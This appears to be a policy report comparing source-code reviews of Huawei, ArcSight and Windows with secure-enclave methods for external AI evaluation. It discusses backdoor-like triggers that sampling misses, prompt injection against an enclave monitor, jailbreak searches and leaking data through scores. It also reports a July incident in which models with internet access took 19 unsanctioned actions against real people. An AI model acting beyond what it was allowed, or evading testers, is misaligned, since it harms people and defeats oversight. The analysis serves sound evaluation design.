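Network equipment runs binaries, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. Binaries are much harder to read, so a supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship something else. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) tried to rule this out by building Huawei's products from source and comparing the results with Huawei's binaries. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that in early 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board called this impractical at any useful scale. By the end of that year, nine years after it opened,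 the centre had verified eight builds, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*.

Britain could learn some things without seeing source code. The centre counted the unsafe functions in a binary, which a skilled buyer of the base station might also have been able to do. Other findings needed Huawei's cooperation. During a visit to Shanghai in June 2018, NCSC officials picked OpenSSL as an example and searched Huawei's live development database with help from its engineers. They found that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones. They could not have learned this about Huawei's general software development by examining a single product. The equivalent in AI would be searching a developer's training records with its staff.

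Huawei got expert reports on its faults. It promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, rewrote some of the worst code after the NCSC insisted, and in 2020 fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported. The board still saw no overall improvement in quality that year.

### What the defects revealed about British concerns

From 2012, the centre normally sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected network operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. Headquarters could therefore see which products Britain examined, which flaws it took most seriously and how skilled its analysts were. For example, the NCSC demanded a complete rewrite of some badly written broadband code that users could reach, while the centre was spending less time on minor flaws.

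Much of this was already public. The board published its full analysis in 2019 and 2020 without a confidential annex, and Huawei knew from its own sales which products British operators used. The private lists of flaws revealed more, because a supplier that already knew of a flaw, or had planted one, could check whether it was listed. If it was missing after a thorough evaluation, the supplier would have good reason to think Britain had overlooked it.

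As a partial defence, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw until Britain had dealt with the risk, as it did in 2019. But the delay also let GCHQ, which spies on foreign communications as well as protecting British ones, study a serious flaw before Huawei could fix it. Networks in 140 countries used Huawei equipment in 2013. There is no public evidence that GCHQ exploited anything the centre found, but the yearly audits wouldn't have detected it if it had, because they checked only whether Huawei was influencing the centre.

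Knowing about the defects was also not enough to predict what Britain would do. In July 2020, the government announced that it would remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. The board's 2021 report links the accompanying advice to new American trade restrictions, which the NCSC expected to make some products too hard to assess. The government has since ended the committee's work and replaced it with oversight inside a ministry, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

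### The Russian review of ArcSight

ArcSight is software that collects activity records from across a computer network and warns analysts of possible attacks. Much of the US military relied on it, and used it to help guard a network for classified information. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made ArcSight, had let a Russian company called Echelon review the software's source code in 2016. HPE needed certification to sell ArcSight to Russia's public sector, and Echelon was working for FSTEC, a Russian defence agency.

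HPE said that such reviews took place under close supervision at one of its research centres outside Russia, and that no code could leave the premises. These conditions made it hard to copy ArcSight, but a reviewer could still remember any weaknesses they found. Americans were mainly worried about these weaknesses. Former intelligence officials told Reuters that the review could help Russia find them and use them to blind the US military to an attack. Echelon's president said he had to report vulnerabilities to the Russian government, though only after telling the developer and getting its permission.

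HPE replied that the review had found no "backdoor vulnerabilities" and called Reuters' questions about possible flaws hypothetical. This leaves open whether Echelon found flaws other than backdoors. Echelon's directors wrote in a 2014 paper that the company had found vulnerabilities in half of the software it reviewed.

Nobody Reuters interviewed knew of an attack that the review had made possible, and an attacker would also have had to get past firewalls and other defences. This is only modestly reassuring, because a state that exploited a flaw it found through the review would have little reason to say so.

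Russia got a chance to check for American spy tools, and HPE got access to Russian customers. The Pentagon carried much of the risk without being part of the deal. HPE hadn't told the agency that maintains the military's networks about the review, and military contracts didn't specifically require it to. That agency hadn't required its own source-code review before buying ArcSight, so Echelon may have known the code better than the Pentagon did. After the report, Senator Jeanne Shaheen wrote to the defense secretary with "deep concerns" (Shaheen, 2017). An AI developer could create the same problem by letting a foreign body test a model used by the armed forces of the developer's own country. A jailbreak that the tester found and kept secret might also work on the military's copy.

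Suppliers could refuse source-code reviews. The security company Symantec turned down Russian requests, while Cisco and SAP agreed to reviews. By the time Reuters published its report, HPE had sold ArcSight, and the head of the ArcSight division said such reviews no longer took place.

### Microsoft's programme for governments

Microsoft launched its Government Security Program in January 2003. Microsoft (2003) named NATO and Atlas, a Russian organisation acting with the authority of a state communications agency, as early members. The head of Atlas said that Russian authorities had been less willing to use Microsoft products because they couldn't see the source code. Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to show governments its code, and it did so free of charge.

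China signed a month later. Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003) records that a Chinese certification centre and seven partner organisations got controlled access to Windows code at a laboratory in Beijing. The partners included a security ministry's research institute and Topsec, a security company.

Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) reports that governments had to read Microsoft's code with a licensed tool and couldn't alter, recompile or disclose it. They could also visit Microsoft for a week or two to study how it developed and tested Windows. Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004) adds that members could see the code of beta versions. About 60 countries qualified, mainly by having laws and policies that discouraged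 their governments from taking Microsoft's intellectual property. That test protected Microsoft against copying but did little to protect its customers against a government that wanted to find flaws and use them.

American diplomats raised this second danger in a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published. *China Hacks Described in Secret U.S. Cables* (Mackie, 2010) reports their concern that Topsec might be connected to hacking sponsored by the Chinese government. *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'* (The Register, 2010) says the cable suggested that China "may have used" its access to develop attacks on Windows. This suspicion doesn't establish that anyone found a usable flaw in the laboratory.

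Microsoft still expanded the programme, announcing a centre in Beijing in 2016 where government experts could inspect its products by hand or with software tools (Microsoft's *New Beijing Transparency Center announced* (2016)). More than 40 countries and international organisations now take part, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. Many can also read selected code through a secure website, which Microsoft says they can use to look for vulnerabilities. The company accepts that governments will find flaws and relies on them to report what they find.

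Microsoft has been stricter about sharing flaws it already knows about. In August 2025, after attackers had compromised dozens of organisations through its SharePoint software, it limited Chinese companies' access to a separate programme that gives security firms information about vulnerabilities. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) treats the decision as a response to repeated Chinese attacks. Early notice of a flaw, whether from this programme or from the reports that China requires from software suppliers, saves an attacker the work of finding it. It is unclear which source helped in these attacks, though, since SharePoint's code is also available to governments in the source-code programme and skilled attackers can find flaws without any of these.

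### Which controls worked

| Control | What it protected | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised premises that no code could leave (ArcSight) | The supplier's code, against copying | Reviewers could remember flaws |
| Read-only access (Microsoft) | The product, against tampering | In 2003, governments couldn't rebuild Windows to check that the code was genuine |
| Security vetting and escorts for new staff (Huawei centre) | Sensitive work, against unsuitable recruits | Cleared staff and officials could still misuse findings |
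| Delayed disclosure of the gravest flaws (Huawei centre) | British networks | Other countries' networks stayed exposed |
| Rebuilding products from source (Huawei centre) | Britain, against a supplier that showed it the wrong code | Only a few products passed in the first nine years |

The evidence is strongest for the rebuilding work, because the centre could check the result directly. Vetting also had a visible effect in 2018, when one recruit failed clearance and had to leave. For the other controls, the only evidence is that no proven theft or attack followed, and either would probably have stayed secret.

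The physical controls were better suited to stopping reviewers from copying the code than from learning about it. They may work less well today, because a reviewer allowed to run tools on the code could use an AI model to search it for flaws.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors can search source code for a banned function, count how often it appears and show the supplier the faulty line. A model's weights have no line that contains the rule for when to refuse a request. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but nobody can check it by reading, the way the Banbury staff checked a base station's code. Supervised, read-only access gives a code reviewer most of what they need, but the same access to weights would be nearly useless to an honest tester, who has to run the model.

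AI testers therefore have to sample behaviour, and a sample can miss something rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 requests. The chance that 1,000 independent tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. A tester would need roughly 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the behaviour depended on a secret phrase, even millions of ordinary tests might miss it. Code reviewers miss things too, but malicious code is there to read even if nothing has ever triggered it. An AI tester needs far more use of the product to reach similar confidence, and each extra run can teach the tester more about the model and the developer more about the tester.

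Stolen model weights would also be easier to exploit than stolen source code, because the weights are already the finished product. The Banbury centre had Huawei's source code but still couldn't easily recreate many of the environments needed to build the finished products.

AI developers face a risk from outputs that suppliers in the older reviews hardly had to consider. A competitor couldn't have built much of ArcSight from its alerts, but it can use a model's outputs to train a rival model through distillation. HPE could let Echelon leave with its conclusions because the valuable code stayed behind. In an AI test, keeping only the weights on the premises would leave the transcripts unprotected.

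However, knowledge of a model may go out of date sooner than knowledge of conventional software. Some of the OpenSSL flaws in Huawei's software had been public for more than a decade, and in 2017 the Pentagon's logistics agency said ArcSight was too embedded to replace without an overhaul. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after about two months, and a weakness that a tester found in one model might not be present in the next.

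Huawei, HPE and Microsoft also had a reason to cooperate, because each wanted to sell, or keep selling, to the country that examined its products. American AI developers mostly keep their frontier models out of China, so a Chinese tester couldn't offer them a market in return for access.

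## Trials of methods that limit what each side learns

Keeping ArcSight's code on guarded premises could stop reviewers from copying it. But an AI tester has to run the model and usually takes the outputs away, while the developer usually receives the questions. Several groups have therefore tried to hide the model from the tester and the questions from the developer at the same time. They have succeeded in small trials, including one with a commercial Google model in 2026, but there is no public record of anyone doing this with an unreleased frontier model.

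### Private questions and hashed answers

The simplest protection for a tester is not to publish its questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark material. MLCommons, an industry consortium, therefore keeps a reserve of prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark that no model has processed. Even the working groups that defined the benchmark's hazards have mostly not seen them.

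Once a tester sends such questions to a developer's servers, they stay private only if the developer keeps its word. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google had previously relied on contracts and "zero-logging", a promise not to store the prompts. These assurances may be enough between companies that can sue each other, but a rival state would have little reason to trust them.

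A tester can also give the developer the questions but hide the answers. It runs each correct answer through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse, and shares only the codes. The developer hashes the model's answers and checks whether the codes match. This works only for answers with one exact form, and short answers are easy to guess. If the answer is one of 100,000 words, an ordinary computer can hash them all almost instantly. A deliberately slow function that takes one second per word would delay the developer by only 28 hours. The developer also sees the questions, which reveal what the tester is worried about.

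### A test inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that runs a program while hiding the program's contents from the machine's owner. According to Anthropic, the main guarantees are that even the operating system can't read the enclave's memory, that debugging tools don't work inside it, and that the hardware can produce a signed proof, called an attestation, of which code the enclave is running.

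Trask and colleagues describe how two organisations can use an enclave for a test. Once they agree to work together, each can share a dummy model or made-up questions so that the other can write compatible software. One of them then rents a suitable server and starts the enclave, which gives it no special power except to switch the machine off.

As the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs a report of the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides compare these hashes with the ones they expect, and send nothing if any differ. If the software is public, anyone can rebuild it and check that it produces the same hashes. Each side includes a fresh random number in its request, which must appear in the signed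 report, so nobody can reuse an old report.

The developer then sends its encrypted model and the tester sends its encrypted questions. Once both have approved the code, the enclave decrypts the material, runs the test and releases only the agreed result. It then shuts down and destroys the temporary key.

Approving the code is difficult when the code is secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending data over a network. The tester can then be confident that the developer's hidden code isn't copying the test questions out of the enclave, without learning how the model works.

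### What the trials measured

| Trial | Model | Hardware | Slowdown from the enclave | Real secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined with AISI and Anthropic staff, 2024 | GPT-2 | One Nvidia H100 graphics chip | Not measured | No |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | Ordinary Amazon processors | About 10% | No |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight Nvidia H200 chips | 7% in normal use, 33% when reading internals | No |
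| Google with AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | One Nvidia H100 chip | Not measured | Yes, on both sides |

The 2024 pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation at all. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, used GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for secret material. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds, and people spent most of the remaining time writing and approving the code. The tester could see the model's full architecture, which a real developer would want to hide. Two years later, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck.

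In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 2.04 for a similar processor without an enclave and 202 for a graphics chip, so nearly all of the slowdown came from the lack of a graphics chip. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, almost 50 times as much as the graphics chip. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which probably explains most of the fall in its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Testers who evaluate a compressed model may therefore underestimate what the original can do.

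Their design also records the result in a public log, with signed hashes of the model and the test. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, customers can check that they are using the version that was tested. This would have helped with GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards AISI couldn't properly test, but only if the enclave had also hashed the safeguards.

The Pour Demain trial is the best evidence that enclaves can handle very large models. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used enclaves from the company Tinfoil. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, by McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil (2026), describes the results. Tinfoil sells this service, but it published the less flattering figures too. Encryption mostly slows the traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips. A model in normal use needs little of that traffic, because the software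 records a long sequence of steps and replays it with one instruction. Researchers who want to copy out the model's activations have to run every step separately, so encryption delays them hundreds of times per token.

The 33% figure also understates how much looking inside a model slows it down, because it compares reading the internals with and without an enclave, and both are slow. In timings for what appears to be a second model, a normal run without an enclave took 0.445 seconds. Reading the internals took 1.567 seconds without an enclave and 2.168 seconds with one, almost five times as long as the normal run. Most of the added time came from the research tool, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better design to remove some of it.

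### How well the Gemini pilot kept its secrets

Google's pilot was the first in which both sides had secrets to protect. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the AILuminate reserve on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to test for content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

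That protection required the testers to trust Google more than the design intends. Enclaves are meant to protect users from the cloud provider, which would have to collude with the chip maker to see their data. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company from which the testers were hiding their questions. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. Parts of the software that ran Gemini were proprietary, and replacing them with open versions would have taken too much work, so the testers couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved operations. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the operating system from its public source. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or OpenMined, disclose all this and add that AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted it.

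The trial may also have revealed an upper limit on the model's size. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. Google ran uncompressed weights on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes two bytes, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has at most 40 billion parameters, unless Google kept part of the model in the server's ordinary memory. A developer could hide its model's size by always using more chips than it needs.

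AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and evaluated them by hand, so the answers themselves left the enclave, rather than only scores. This mattered little because the model was small and already on sale. With an unreleased model, a tester could have collected answers for distillation without the developer seeing any of them.

### Where the machine stands and who works there

Enclaves are much weaker against someone who can open the machine. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech broke Intel's and AMD's versions with an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted the keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can also undermine Nvidia's protections and run an AI model without an enclave while appearing to use one. The Gemini pilot relied on Intel's and Nvidia's technology. There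 is no sign that anyone attacked it, but a state with its own data centre and hardware specialists could plausibly do so if the test mattered enough.

The choice of premises determines whose secrets are most exposed. A developer that hosts the machine could open it and read the tester's questions. A tester that hosts it could take the model's weights, which are worth far more than most sets of questions and can't be made secret again once stolen, so a frontier developer would probably refuse to let a rival host. At a neutral site, both sides could seal the machine and post guards, but each would worry that the other had recruited the site's staff. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes three hosting arrangements that distribute trust differently, so that developers with different concerns can take part.

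Older methods rely on controlling people. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts and staff screening, all of which other industries use routinely. These suit a tester who needs to read a description of the training data and leave without a copy, though the tester could still remember what it said. Classified facilities suit a government that tests its own country's models, but rivals probably wouldn't agree on one. A compromise, based on the Huawei centre, would be for the developer to employ the people who run the tests and for the tester's government to vet them. But those employees would see both sides' secrets, and each side would have to believe that they were loyal to it.

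### The conflict over logs

The RUSI taskforce's recommended controls mostly protect the developer. Hurel and colleagues divide them into technical, procedural and contractual measures.

| Kind | Examples | How it protects the developer | What it means for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Enclaves, areas that data can't leave, access limited to the agreed task, accounts that expire automatically | The tester can't easily copy the model or use it for other work | Enclaves can hide its questions, but limits on tasks require it to describe them |
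| Procedural | Session logs, reviews of query patterns, staff screening | The developer can spot distillation or misuse | The developer sees its questions and learns who works for it |
| Contractual | Bans on collecting outputs for distillation, destruction of data, a duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours | The developer can sue and learns quickly about problems | It must reveal important findings, perhaps before its own government has acted on them |

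Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical measures and for reviewing query patterns, and make most of the other measures a joint responsibility. Contracts would be especially weak between rival states, because neither would trust the other's courts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats the tester's privacy as part of the same problem.

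The interests of developers and testers conflict most clearly over session logs. A developer that reads every query can notice if a supposed hacking test contains thousands of varied maths problems, which would be odd for a safety test but useful for distillation. But the developer also learns from the logs what the tester cares about. If an enclave hides the queries, the developer loses its best chance of noticing distillation. The EU's new rules favour the tester, since the Commission can have logging of its access switched off.

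The two sides can avoid much of this conflict if no text leaves the enclave. AISI's main results on whether Astra would attack outsiders were two counts, one from 499 runs and the other from 500. There are 500 possible totals for the first and 501 for the second, so the pair carries at most

log₂(500 × 501) ≈ 18 bits

Nobody could train a useful model on 18 bits, so the developer would have little need to guard against distillation by reading the queries. The weights couldn't leak out this way either, because a model the size of GLM-5.1 takes up about three trillion bits even at four bits per parameter.

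Small secrets could still leak. A model width below 16,384 fits in 14 bits, so a dishonest tester whose code could read the width could disguise it as a pair of test results. To prevent this, the developer would have to inspect the test code or block every operation that reveals such details. A tester could also ask whether the model can break into a particular piece of real software. From a "yes", the tester's hackers would learn where to look, though not what the flaw is.

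If the tester needs to see the text, the two sides could compromise by keeping logs that neither can read alone. *Auditor in a box* describes a prototype for monitoring AI traffic in which the company stores encrypted logs that only an enclave can open. Both parties sign a plan that specifies which questions the company may ask about the logs. An AI model in the enclave rejects any other question and releases an agreed answer, which can be as little as one bit. In a cross-border test, the developer might be allowed to ask whether more than a tenth of the queries were unrelated to hacking, and would get a yes or no without seeing the queries.

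The tester would still have to reveal the general subject when it negotiated the plan. It could also try to fool the model in the enclave by hiding instructions in its queries, and because the prototype uses openly available models, it could practise on an identical copy first. The article suggests choosing at random from several models, so that an attack would have to work on all of them. If the model wrongly flagged an innocent tester, the tester could clear itself by submitting a further question for the enclave to check. The design is a promising way to handle the conflict over logs, but there is not yet evidence that rivals could rely on it. No determined opponent has tested the prototype, and its public demo lets anyone sign in as both parties.

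### Which tests can return only a score

Whether a test fits this approach depends mostly on whether software can mark it and whether the tester needs to know why the model succeeded or failed.

| Test | Does a score suffice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with fixed answers | Yes | Software can mark them |
| Estimating the odds of a rare dangerous answer | Yes | The enclave can use token probabilities without releasing them |
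| Breaking into a simulated network | Partly | Software can check for success, but not always for faults in the test |
| Judging whether free-form answers are harmful | Partly | Another model would have to mark them inside the enclave |
| Searching for jailbreaks | Partly | An automated search could report its success rate, but the developer needs the details to fix a flaw |
| Hacking tests with live internet access | No | The model has to contact outside systems |
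| Open-ended probing by experts | No | Each question depends on the last answer |

AISI's Zero Energy network seems well suited to a scores-only test, because the model either obtains the administrator's password hash or doesn't. An enclave that held both the model and the simulated network could also let AISI reuse five months of work without showing it to the developer. But AISI would have learned only how often each model succeeded, so it might have missed the mistake in the router's settings and wouldn't have seen the models' new techniques.

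The July incident, in which models with internet access acted against real people, was a harder case. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI probably wouldn't have designed a score for something it hadn't expected. A sealed enclave would have kept the models away from real people, but AISI wouldn't have discovered that they would act this way.

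Expert probing also depends on people who can explain the system, and a number from an enclave can't replace conversations like those between AISI and Anthropic's staff. *Auditor in a box* suggests combining such conversations with automatic checks. METR has already placed a tester inside Anthropic. Someone in that position could work out which questions matter, set up an automatic check that reports one bit a week, and return periodically to make sure it still covers the right systems. Outsiders would need deep access less often but would still learn a lot on each visit.

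### What a rival would still have to trust

A Chinese tester using the hardware in these trials would have to trust American chip makers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia certify their own chips, and nobody outside those companies can fully check the lowest layers of software. The tester would have to assume that the US government hadn't obtained the signing keys or persuaded a manufacturer to add a hidden weakness. An American developer would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

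Using both countries' hardware would help with only part of this. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same test on several kinds of enclave makes the result more credible, because a cheat would have to compromise all of them. But each enclave would hold the model and the questions, so a single compromised one could leak everything. Rivals could use this approach with an old model and questions whose leak would do little harm, but probably not with their best ones.

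The tester would also have to trust the developer to supply the right model. An attestation proves which file ran, but the developer could have submitted a weaker version. If the developer later sold the model through an enclave, customers could compare its hash with the tested file's and discover the switch. This check wouldn't work for a model kept for internal use, because the tester would have no second hash to compare.
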